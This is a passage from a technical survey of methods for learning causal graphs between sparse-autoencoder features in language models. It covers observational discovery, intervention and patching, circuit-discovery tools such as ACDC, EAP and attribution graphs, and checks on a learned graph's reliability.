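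Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, adapted the method to GPT models, where the order is known because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. They divide each row of M by its diagonal entry and interpret the result as total effects. For example, if the second token gives 25 percent of its attention to the first and 75 percent to itself, the first token's total effect on it is 1/3. In tests on Othello and chess, a model trained on real games was more likely to produce a legal move after a random sequence when the recovered structure had high confidence. This correlation does not establish that the model uses the recovered edges.

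The noise assumption is doubtful again, because ABCD treats the value vectors as independent noise even though earlier layers have already moved information between tokens. Attention weights are also never negative, so in the GPT version no token can have a negative total effect on another. ABCD may be useful for a quick graph over the tokens of one input, but it cannot identify which SAE feature influences which.

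*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a related idea to time series. It trains a transformer to forecast the series and identifies the parents of each variable from the gradients of the forecast with respect to past values. Under the paper's assumptions, these gradients recover the true parents. The resulting graph describes the variables in the data, not the features of an existing network. The method could suit feature activations recorded token by token, if past values contain all the relevant causes.

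### Learning the features and the graph together

The methods so far all take the features as given, so a poor dictionary can lead to a wrong graph. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables themselves, and sometimes their graph too, but it requires further assumptions.

*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a hierarchy of discrete concepts can be recovered from data such as images under certain conditions. The image must determine the concepts, no two hidden concepts may have identical neighbours, and no lowest-level concept may influence only a subset of what another influences. The last condition is plausible for concepts such as an eye and an ear, which occupy different parts of an image. It seems false for activation vectors, because a typical feature direction has non-zero values in nearly all entries.

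Shen and colleagues' AG-SAE works directly on language-model activations. It gives each feature a set of broader parents, so a feature for French wine might have the parents "French" and "wine". The parents must usually all be active when the child is, their combined contribution must resemble the child's, and the child must still improve the reconstruction. AG-SAE compares whole parent sets, retrains the dictionary to fit the chosen graph, and repeats these steps until the graph and dictionary are stable.

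AG-SAE recovered every parent set in a toy model where the correct parents were known, and its features had stronger effects under intervention than those of ordinary SAEs. But an arrow in its graph means that one feature is broader than another, not that it causes the other, and all the features come from one layer. Training also rewards features for fitting the graph, so a good fit is weak evidence that the structure was already there. AG-SAE is worth trying for organising a dictionary, but its graph cannot serve as a model graph.

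Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, learn a few concepts that control a chosen behaviour, such as refusal. They assume that the log-odds of the behaviours are linear in the concepts, and that for each concept, some pair of behaviours differs only in that concept. On simulated data with two concepts and linear mixing, the learned concepts had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder. With three concepts and the hardest mixing, the correlation was 0.89, barely above the 0.86 of an autoencoder also trained to predict the behaviour. The method suits a narrow behaviour controlled by a handful of concepts. It fails if behaviours change only when several concepts change together, and it returns no graph, so another method would still have to find the edges between the concepts.

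## Learning edges by intervening on the network

All the methods so far infer arrows from undisturbed activations. In a model graph, arrows can be tested more directly by changing a feature during the forward pass and recording what happens to later ones. A network can process the same prompt twice, once normally and once with a single feature changed, whereas a drug trial has to compare groups because no patient can both take the drug and go without it. The forward pass adds no noise, so any difference between the two runs comes from the change, apart from rounding.

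In the noisy three-feature example, regression on 1,000 rows estimates the weight of A → C with a standard error of about 0.07. If the researcher instead reruns a single row with A raised by 1 and U and V unchanged, C rises by exactly 2, which is the total effect of A on C. Intervening introduces sampling error only when the effect differs between prompts and the researcher wants an average.

The experiment also works without causal sufficiency. When column A is missing, regressing C on B gives a coefficient of 0.9. Raising B by 1 in the experiment raises C by 0.5, which is the correct effect, because setting B does not change A.

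Comparing a normal run with one in which a single feature is altered shows that feature's effect on every later feature. With 64 features and 1,000 prompts, 64,000 altered runs and 1,000 normal ones are enough to measure the total effects for all 2,016 pairs. If the intervention sets features to zero, the researcher can skip any feature that is already off on a given prompt, since zeroing it changes nothing.

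### Setting up an experiment

Suppose feature i has activation f on some token and the researcher wants it to be f′. The usual edit adds the difference to the activation vector along the feature's decoder direction v:

x′ = x + (f′ − f)v

This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines all its interventions this way. Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction after the change would also delete the error. Later layers would then react to both changes, and the researcher could mistake the effect of the missing error for an effect of the feature.

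The replacement value f′ determines what the experiment compares:

| Replacement | Comparison | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The feature is absent | Unusual for a feature that is nearly always on |
| Mean over prompts | The feature carries no information about this prompt | May be a value the feature never takes |
| Value from another prompt | One specific alternative | Misses features that both prompts share |

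Ablation sets a feature to zero or to its mean, while patching copies in its value from another prompt. Marks and colleagues patch between paired prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A feature for plural nouns has different values in the two prompts, so patching it can show its effect on the choice between "is" and "are". A feature that responds equally to any noun has the same value in both, so patching it does nothing, even if the network needs it to choose a verb at all.

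The token position of an intervention matters because attention copies information between tokens. If the researcher removes a feature from the last token only, the same information may still reach later layers from an earlier token. Guo and colleagues zero features at every position except the first.

When testing an edge, it is usually better to measure the target feature's encoder score before ReLU or TopK than its activation, because the score of an inactive feature can change a lot while its activation stays at zero. Marks and colleagues average the signed effects before comparing the result with a threshold. This can hide an edge that raises the target on some prompts and lowers it on others, because the effects cancel. Recording the average absolute effect as well would reveal such edges.

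### Total and direct effects

Raising A by 1 in the example raises B by 2 and C by 2. To measure the direct effect of A on C, the researcher raises A by 1 while holding B at its value from the normal run. C then rises by 1.

It isn't necessary to hold features fixed in a linear system, because the direct effects follow from the total ones. Let T be the matrix of total effects, with a row for each feature the researcher raises by 1:

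| Raised by 1 | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A total effect is the sum over all paths, and a path of k arrows contributes the product of its k weights. With W as the matrix of direct weights, this gives T = I + W + W² + …, which equals (I − W)⁻¹ for a DAG. Solving for W gives

W = I − T⁻¹

For this table, the result is 2 for A → B, 1 for A → C and 0.5 for B → C, which are the true weights. The entry for A → C is the total effect minus the part that passes through B, which is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

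The formula also handles the cancelling example, C = −A + 0.5B + V. Raising A leaves C unchanged, so a researcher who keeps only pairs with a non-zero total effect misses the edge from A to C. The formula recovers this edge by giving a direct effect of 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1.

"Direct" always means direct relative to the listed features. If B is not on the list, the direct effect of A on C is 2. Effects that travel through the SAE's error or through unlisted features also count as direct, so adding features to the list can split one arrow into several. Leaving out an intermediate step therefore changes what an arrow stands for, although leaving out a common cause does no harm.

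The formula is exact only for linear systems. Suppose B = 2A and C = A × B, and A goes from 1 to 2. C then goes from 2 to 8, a total effect of 6. Holding B at 2 gives a direct effect of 2. Leaving A at 1 and raising B to 4 gives an effect of 2 through B. The remaining 2 appears only when A and B change together, so the direct effect and the effect through B do not add up to the total. Attention also multiplies quantities, because one part of the network determines which positions a head attends to and another determines what it copies from them. For features linked by attention, measuring the direct effect with the other features held fixed is therefore safer than calculating it from T.

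### When observation cannot decide

PC and regression both failed on the noiseless version of the example, where B always equals 2A. Setting B to a new value removes its dependence on A, and C changes by 0.5 for each unit change in B. The table of total effects is the same as before, so W = I − T⁻¹ gives the same three weights.

Guo and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for activations that vary only in some directions across the observed prompts, and an intervention that moves them in another direction on average. Without further assumptions about how the network responds, the observations are compatible with an average first-order effect of any size or sign. In their smallest example, two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a slope of 1, but changing the first doesn't change the output. Two near-duplicate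 SAE features would behave the same way.

The theorem applies to any score calculated from the same table, including correlations, rank tests and probes, so it also limits more sophisticated observational methods. Avoiding this limit requires using the network itself, either by running the intervention or by calculating gradients.

The experiment tests the network in a state that text never produces, because B always equals 2A when the network processes text. This makes no difference in a linear example, but a real network might respond quite differently in such a state than it does on text.

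### ACDC and the removal of edges

Interpretability researchers developed their own methods for finding edges by intervention, usually called circuit discovery. A circuit is the part of a network that produces some behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form. Finding its edges is structure learning restricted to edges that matter for that behaviour.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, resembles PC in that it starts with every possible edge and deletes the ones it can do without. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers. These components all add their outputs to a shared activation vector, so the input of a later component is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. ACDC can therefore cut a single edge by replacing one contribution to one input:

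1. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the contribution with its value from an altered prompt.
3. Measure how far the network's output distribution moves from the original.
4. If the distance grows by less than a threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC's threshold is a minimum effect size, which PC lacks. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

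ACDC is slow because it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Like the original PC, it can also return different graphs when it tests the edges in a different order. If two edges carry the same information, it deletes the first one it tests and keeps the second.

### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with one calculation. If m is the outcome and a is an activation, the effect of changing a from its normal value to a patched one is approximately

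effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a_patched − a_normal)

One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every activation's effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP), introduced by Aaquib Syed and colleagues in 2023, estimates each edge's effect in a similar way, by multiplying the change in the source's output by the gradient of the outcome with respect to the target's input.

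The approximation fails when the response levels off. Let E = min(1, D) and suppose D is 3. Setting D to 0 lowers E by 1, but the gradient at D = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the patched and original values. Marks and colleagues use ten points, starting at the patched value. In this example, the points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the first four and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4. The estimated effect is 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2, reasonably close to the true −1.

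EAP-IG, by Michael Hanna and colleagues (2024), combines EAP with integrated gradients. (This is the method that CircuitLasso roughly matched in accuracy on small transformers with known circuits.)

For SAE features, Marks and colleagues found that the simple gradient estimates most effects accurately but underestimates those for the first MLP layer and the early activation vectors, where integrated gradients help considerably. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's predictions with measured effects in four language models. For small steps along a feature's direction, the two were almost identical. For steps scaled to the feature's largest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all features. At five times that size, the prediction was usually off by more than half the predicted effect.

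A reasonable procedure is to rank all candidate edges by gradient, then run real interventions on the strongest ones and on a random sample of the rest. The sample gives an estimate of how many edges the gradient misses.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate effects in their graphs of feature-position pairs and error nodes. They first estimate each node's effect on the outcome and discard nodes whose effect is below a threshold. They then estimate the effects of the edges between the remaining nodes and discard the weak edges.

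The weight of an edge from feature i to feature j is the product of three numbers: the change in i, the effect of i on j, and the effect of j on the outcome. It measures how much i influences the outcome through j. An edge can be missing because j doesn't affect the chosen outcome, even if i strongly influences j. Someone who wants a general graph of the model should leave out the third factor.

Marks and colleagues tested circuits for subject–verb agreement by setting every node outside the circuit to its average and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. Feature circuits with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of each model's performance. Neuron circuits needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half.

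This comparison favours the features, because a single error node contains a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the main activation vectors severely damaged performance. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to specific words and the test prompts used different words.

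The test removes nodes and never a single edge, so the results support the choice of nodes more than the edges. The edges still suggested a plausible mechanism. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause and help carry that information past it. The circuit drawn for Pythia had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21 percent of the behaviour, because Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that kept it small enough to label by hand.

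### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs. The method makes the network easier to analyse before measuring any edges. It replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. For a given prompt, it also freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers.

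With these parts frozen, each feature's encoder score is a linear function of the activations of earlier features. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which is the sum of all the linear routes to the target. These weights are exact direct effects, so they avoid the gradient error that affects attribution patching. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Pruning removes nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

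This exactness holds only for the replacement model. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs without error corrections, the model's outputs matched the original's in only about half of cases. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what a head copied from a token but not why the head attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features in the original model.

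| Method | Nodes | Meaning of an edge weight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Heads and MLP layers | Change in output when the edge is cut | One forward pass per edge |
| EAP | Heads and MLP layers | Gradient estimate of that change | Two forward passes, one backward |
| EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers | The same, averaged over several points | Several backward passes |
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE features and errors | Estimated effect on the outcome through this edge | Gradients at ten points, layer by layer |
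| Attribution graphs | Transcoder features and errors | Contribution of the source to the target's score | Training the transcoder, then one backward pass per target |

### Combining observations with experiments

Statisticians have a separate family of methods for fields where nobody can observe the same case both with and without an intervention. For example, a biologist who switches off a gene gets data from altered cells and normal cells, but never from the same cell in both states. These methods search for a single DAG that fits both the observational data and the data from each experiment.

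Experiments shrink the Markov equivalence class. Setting a variable removes the arrows into it, so two equivalent DAGs become distinguishable if an experiment removes an edge from one and not from the other. For the noisy example, PC and GES return an undirected triangle. If the researcher sets B at random, A no longer depends on B, so the edge between them must be A → B. C still depends on B, so that edge is B → C. The remaining edge must be A → C, since the reverse would create a cycle. This one experiment directs all three edges, whereas setting A would have directed only the two edges at A.

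Greedy interventional equivalence search (GIES), by Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann (2012), extends GES to data that include interventions. When the experimenter has set B in a row of data, that row contains no information about the usual causes of B, so GIES leaves it out when scoring B's parents but still uses it for every other variable. The search moves between the smaller equivalence classes that the experiments allow. Ejaz and Bareinboim point out that GIES, unlike GES, is not guaranteed to find the right class even with unlimited data.

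IGSP (interventional greedy sparsest permutation; Yuhao Wang and colleagues, 2017) does have such a guarantee under its assumptions. It searches over orderings of the variables for a sparse graph and checks whether relations between variables stay the same across experiments. If B causes C, setting B should leave the distribution of C given its parents unchanged. IGSP can use any suitable independence test, so it doesn't require linear relations.

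DCDI (differentiable causal discovery from interventional data), by Philippe Brouillard and colleagues (2020), is the counterpart of NOTEARS for data from interventions. It models each variable with a neural network and uses the same penalty on loops, but gives a variable separate parameters in the experiments that targeted it. It can also learn which variables an experiment affected when the researcher doesn't know. Its main simulations had only 10 or 20 variables.

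LGES first learns a CPDAG from observational data, then uses experiments to orient its undirected edges. For each undirected edge X – Y, it takes rows in which the experimenter set X but not Y, and compares the score of Y with and without X as a parent. If X improves the score, the edge becomes X → Y, and otherwise Y → X. LGES then applies Meek's rules to orient any other edges that the new arrows determine. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that this finds the correct equivalence class as the sample size goes to infinity. They tested it with 10,000 observational rows, one experimental target for every ten variables, and 1,000 rows per experiment. It was up to ten times faster than GIES and about as accurate.

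The proof assumes that the CPDAG from the first step is correct, and experiments can only direct its edges, not add or remove them. This is a serious drawback for SAE features, because near-duplicates mainly cause errors in which edges are present. In the noiseless example, the first step can drop an edge into C, and no amount of experimental data would restore it.

The type of intervention matters too. LGES assumes that the experiment cuts the variable off from its parents, as setting it to a fixed or random value does. Steering adds a constant to the feature's existing value, so its parents still influence it. Later versions of IGSP and DCDI allow such partial interventions.

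For a model graph, these methods discard the most useful evidence, which is the comparison of two runs on the same prompt. They are more useful for a data graph, where the experiment can be an edit to the text. For example, a researcher could replace storms with strikes in a set of news reports and record the features again. Such an edit affects many features at once, and nobody knows in advance exactly which, so DCDI would suit it because it can handle unknown intervention targets.

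### How many experiments are enough

Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved the main results in 2005 and 2006, assuming no hidden causes and no loops. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the causal relations among N variables, and in the worst case necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough. For 64 features, 63 experiments are enough in the first case and 7 in the second.

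A correct CPDAG reduces the number of experiments further. Hauser and Bühlmann showed in 2014 that the worst case needs log₂(s) experiments, rounded up, where s is the same group size that limits the number of independence tests. The triangle has s = 3, so two experiments are always enough, although choosing B in the example happened to require only one.

These results give the number of experiments needed, assuming unlimited rows in each. They also concern the direction of edges, which is already known in a model graph, so experiments there are for finding which edges exist and how strong they are. In a linear system with p features, changing each feature except the last fills in the whole matrix T, so p − 1 altered runs are enough for one prompt. If each feature has only a few parents, a researcher can change many features at random in every run and estimate the weights by sparse regression,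 which may take far fewer runs.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, made random changes of this kind to image classifiers. They trained autoencoders at three or four depths of each network, set each autoencoder feature to zero independently with probability 0.1, and fitted a probabilistic model to the results. In a pedestrian detector, the feature with the largest effect changed the output probability by 0.17 on average, and a feature that responded to feet changed it by less than 0.001. Setting features to zero at random removes the confounding between them that would affect purely observational data. But they didn't learn which edges exist, because their model connects every feature to every feature at the previous level.

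### Discovery scores compared with measured effects

Interventions would add little if observational scores already identified the features that matter. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Their observational method was linear probes, which predict the answer's log-probability from a feature's direction at the last token. They computed gradient estimates with one backward pass per prompt.

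When single features were set to zero, the gradient predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97 percent of the cases with a non-zero effect, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe. The typical effect per unit of change was 3 to 5 percent of the probe's coefficient.

The success rate is below that of a coin toss because the probe reads only the last token. Many features are never active there, so the probe predicts no change when they are removed, which Guo and colleagues count as a failure. This happens with about a third of the features selected on GPT-2 and the Gemma models. Averaging over all positions gives a fairer comparison, but the probes still overestimated the effects overall. These tests measured effects on the model's answer, but a later feature's encoder score is also calculated from the same activations, so the argument applies to edges too.

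Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap for grammar. In Pythia-70M, removing certain plural features from a subject such as "men" makes the model predict a singular verb, but only some of the features active on plural nouns affect the verb. Intervening also showed that features for singular nouns have less effect than those for plural nouns, which a table of activations would not show. This difference suggests that the model treats singular as the default.

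Observational scores can still narrow down the candidates. Guo and colleagues recommend them for this, and say that claims about an intervention need evidence about that intervention.

### Backups and redundancy

An edge can exist even when an intervention has no effect. Suppose E = min(1, D₁ + D₂) and both D₁ and D₂ are 1. Removing either one alone leaves E at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient of E with respect to each is also zero. Intervening on one feature at a time would therefore miss both edges into E, as PC does with near-duplicates.

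A network can also compensate actively when a component is removed. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When they removed the three attention heads that mainly copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying.

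*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied the same task with an SAE trained on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. It selected features that fire strongly when a particular name is the right answer and weakly when that name is wrong. Removing one such feature reduced the model's preference for the associated name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits, by about 0.7 from an average of 3.8. Removing 15 at once still left the model correct on 98.4 percent of prompts.

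Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each feature affects only prompts with its own name, so removing 15 features for different names affects any one prompt little more than removing one. A loss of 0.7 from a margin of 3.8 would also rarely change the answer, even without redundant pathways. Accuracy was already 98.4 percent after the first removal and stayed there as more features were removed.

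He also reports that the most selective features had the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. But this is based on ten features, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The effects also depended on the prompts' wording, which is a more useful finding for learning edges. When he rephrased the prompts, the features fired almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The effects of whole attention heads hardly changed. An edge between features may therefore hold for only one template, so researchers should measure it on several.

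The choice of SAE also matters. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing such a feature significantly lowered the score of its word in 178 of 208 layers. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, however, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98 percent of cases. Features from two other families showed much less redundancy, even on the same language model. Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the SAEs were trained, because changing only the activation function didn't explain it.

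When another component compensates for a removed feature, holding that component at its normal value reveals the feature's direct effect. If removing D lowers the output by 1 and a backup adds back 0.7, the total effect is 0.3, but the effect with the backup held fixed is 1. This doesn't help with D₁ and D₂, where the response is saturated, so the researcher has to remove them together. Testing all 2,016 pairs among 64 features is feasible. For larger sets, it makes sense to test groups of features with similar decoder directions or activations.

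### Overlapping features and unnatural values

The edit x′ = x + (f′ − f)v changes more than one feature if other features' directions overlap with v. Suppose the directions of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and C depends on A with weight 1 and on B with weight 0.5. Adding one unit of B's direction also adds 0.3 units along A's, so C rises by 0.8 instead of 0.5. The measurement is correct for this edit, but attributing the whole rise to B overstates B's effect, because 0.3 of it comes from A.

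An SAE cannot avoid such overlap, because it has more features than the activation vector has entries. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use the Welch bound, a classical result, to describe the minimum overlap. For their SAE, which has 65,536 features on the 2,304-entry vectors of Gemma 2 2B, the bound implies a typical cosine similarity of at least 0.02. That is tiny for any one pair, but each feature overlaps with 65,535 others. Miller et al. also prove, for a linear model of the features, that the average squared similarity limits how far the effect of an intervention can differ from the intended one.

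To reduce overlap, they train the SAE with a penalty on it and then adjust the language model to work with the SAE. To test this, they swapped features that represent male first names while the model solved arithmetic problems. The answer contained the new name in 74.9 percent of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2 percent without it, while accuracy on the problems was about the same. This shows that overlap makes interventions less precise and can be reduced. But the procedure alters the language model, so it is better suited to building an interpretable model than to finding the graph of an existing one. For an existing model, a researcher can list the features that overlap most with the source and check whether changing them has the same effect on the target.

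Another difficulty is choosing how large a change to make. Miller and colleagues tried inserted values between 10 and 500 and settled on 200, mainly because it removed the old name best. That is sensible for steering, but the size of the effect at that value may not apply to ordinary text. Harradon and colleagues warned in 2018 that changing activations directly can produce combinations that no input would cause, with misleading results. They hoped to avoid this by changing autoencoder features instead, because the decoder preserves the usual relations between neurons. This can only partly work, because the features also occur in typical combinations, which changing one feature can break.

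Patching in a feature's value from a real prompt keeps it within its natural range, though its combination with the other features may still be new. Repeating the experiment with half the change tests whether the edge has a single strength. If the effect isn't roughly halved, it doesn't, and the edge should be reported along with the size of the change.

### A negative replication

In a LessWrong post, David describes trying to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 Small with the method of Marks and colleagues. He used five prompts, such as "The biggest name in basketball is Michael". For each, he found the feature with the largest estimated effect on the prediction and checked which tokens it promoted. These tokens matched the model's top choice for only two prompts, where the top choices were a closing bracket and the word "question". Even then, the strongest edges into the feature came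 from features whose meaning was unclear or seemed unrelated.

The replication also had to correct for indirect paths. The gradient of C with respect to A includes the effect through B, so the project subtracted that effect to get the direct edge, as in the calculation 2 − 2 × 0.5 above. With four components in a row, the edge from the first to the last requires three such corrections, and an error in any of them affects the result.

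David concludes that ordinary SAEs describe each layer too locally for their features to form a complete explanation, and that cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary. He cites Anthropic's account of how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers as an explanation that meets his standard.

Five prompts are too few to settle this, and the setup differed from the original. The project estimated effects on the prediction loss for single prompts, whereas Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on many pairs of prompts that differ in one grammatical property. It also used the simple gradient, which they had found unreliable in early layers. The project judged the graph by whether a person could understand it, which doesn't establish whether its edges are correct. An edge from a feature with no clear meaning may still be a real step in the computation. Removing the source feature and measuring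 the target would show whether it is, and David reports that the removals he tried on easily interpreted features had sensible effects.

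## Checking a learned graph

Discovery methods return a graph even from noise, so a graph's plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. These need only the table of activations, and can expose a bad graph but not confirm a good one. Later checks compare the graph with a known answer or with the network itself.

### Does the same graph come back?

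The first check is to repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap samples of the prompts. Each sample contains as many prompts as the original table, drawn with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37 percent don't appear at all. After 100 repetitions, the researcher records each edge's frequency, the share of the graphs that contain it. An edge whose test statistic only just passed PC's threshold of 1.96 will have a frequency of about 50 percent, and one with a statistic of 3.2 will have a frequency of about 90 percent.

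Bootstrapping makes PC's tests find dependence too often. Each resample contains the chance correlations of the original table and adds its own, which doubles the variance of the test statistic for unrelated features. At the 5 percent level, PC then labels about 17 percent of unrelated pairs as dependent. Running PC on half the prompts, drawn without replacement, avoids this but misses more weak edges.

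Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, bootstrapped circuits found with EAP and its variants, the gradient methods for scoring edges. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of a Llama model on three language tasks. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56, equivalent to two circuits of equal size sharing about 72 percent of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8, or about 89 percent shared edges, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

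Some of this instability comes from the network, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The next step is to rerun the analysis with different settings and a different method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

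They also checked whether different prompts have similar circuits. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring 10 percent of nodes, then collected the nodes that recurred in at least half the prompts. When the nodes were attention heads and MLP layers, these recurring nodes typically made up 89 percent of a prompt's circuit under EAP-IG. For single neurons the figure was 4 percent, and preliminary results for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were only slightly better. A feature graph averaged over many prompts may therefore describe few of them well.

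Rerunning the algorithm with new random seeds shows whether the optimiser reaches the same answer each time. For order-dependent versions of PC, the equivalent check is to shuffle the columns. Retraining the SAE is a stricter test because it changes the graph's nodes. The researcher first has to match features between the two SAEs, for instance by pairing those whose activations correlate most strongly on held-out prompts. If 80 percent of features have a match, only about 64 percent of edges can have a match at both ends. An edge that disappears after retraining may reflect the old SAE rather than the network.

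None of these repetitions exposes an error that occurs every time, such as the bias from a missing common cause.

### Graphs learned on subsets of the features

Changing the features in the table can expose some errors that resampling the prompts does not. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara et al., 2023) gives an example in which PC draws the edge between X and Y one way when the third variable is Z₁ and the other way when it is Z₂. At least one of the graphs must be wrong. The cause is a coincidental independence in the underlying distribution, so more rows would not reveal the error.

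The researcher learns one graph on all the features and others on subsets, then compares each subset's learned graph with the graph that the full one implies for that subset. The implied graph must keep relationships that arise through omitted features, which would be lost if their nodes were simply deleted. If the full graph contains A → B → C and the subset lacks B, the implied graph should contain A → C. If the subset lacks a common cause of two features, the implied graph should contain a bidirected edge between them. One incompatibility score is the average structural Hamming distance between the implied and learned graphs. For linear models, Faller and colleagues also define a score that counts the pairs of variables for which the graphs imply conflicting causal effects.

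They tested this second score on 100 simulated datasets with RCD, a method for linear non-Gaussian data that allows hidden causes. Graphs with worse scores tended to be further from the true graph, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the true graph's density. When they used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, it picked the better one or an equally good one in 72 percent of datasets, compared with about 52 percent for a random choice. The score therefore helps, but it can still pick the worse setting.

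Faller and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient. A method that orders variables by a fixed property of each column, such as its entropy, and then draws every possible edge will always pass. NOTEARS could similarly pass with wrong directions if they come from the columns' variances, which don't change when other columns are removed. PC and GES can also fail merely because a subset leaves out a common cause. The test is fairer with methods that allow hidden causes.

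### Null controls

A null control runs the same procedure on data with no edges to find. The simplest one shuffles each column separately across prompts, moving each prompt's values in that column as a block, and then learns a graph with the same settings. If the real table gives 250 edges and shuffled ones average 60, chance alone could account for up to about a quarter of the real graph. For methods that always return a fixed number of edges, the researcher should compare edge strengths instead. Shuffling also removes the effects of common causes, so this control can't detect the false edges they produce.

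A stricter control is to train an SAE on the activations of an untrained network of the same design and repeat the rest of the analysis. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods are prone to "dead salmon" artifacts, named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. If the untrained network gives an equally large graph with equally good scores, those scores are not evidence of anything the model learned. The edges may still be real, because each layer affects the next even when the weights are random.

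The third control compares the learned graph with a random graph that keeps each feature's number of incoming arrows and number of outgoing arrows. The random graph comes from many swaps that each replace two arrows, i → j and k → l, with i → l and k → j while respecting the layer order. Any measure of quality should be clearly better for the learned graph than for the random one. The Causal Fidelity Score lacked this control, and random features without outgoing arrows inflated the score. Faller and colleagues mention a related test by Eulig and colleagues, which rejects a graph unless it matches the conditional independences in the data significantly better than a random baseline does.

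### Scoring against a known graph

Researchers can count a learned graph's errors directly when they know the true graph, as with simulated data or a network built to contain a known circuit. The usual measure is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges they would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Precision is the share of learned edges that are correct, and recall is the share of true edges that the method found.

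SHD can be misleading on its own. Suppose there are 64 features and 230 true arrows, and a method returns 100 correct arrows and 150 wrong ones, none of which is a true arrow reversed. The learned graph has an SHD of 280, because correcting it takes 150 deletions and 130 additions. An empty graph is useless but has a better SHD of 230. The learned graph has a precision of 40 percent and a recall of 43 percent. An arrow drawn at random from the 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible arrows is correct 5.7 percent of the time, so the learned graph's precision is seven times chance.

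A graph with no reversed arrows has a lower SHD than the empty graph only if more than half its arrows are right. That is a strict standard for someone who wants a shortlist of edges to test. The comparison with chance also depends on prior knowledge. If the layer order gives every direction, only 2,016 arrows are possible, and getting 40 percent right is 3.5 times chance. For methods that leave edges undirected, a fair comparison is with the CPDAG of the true graph.

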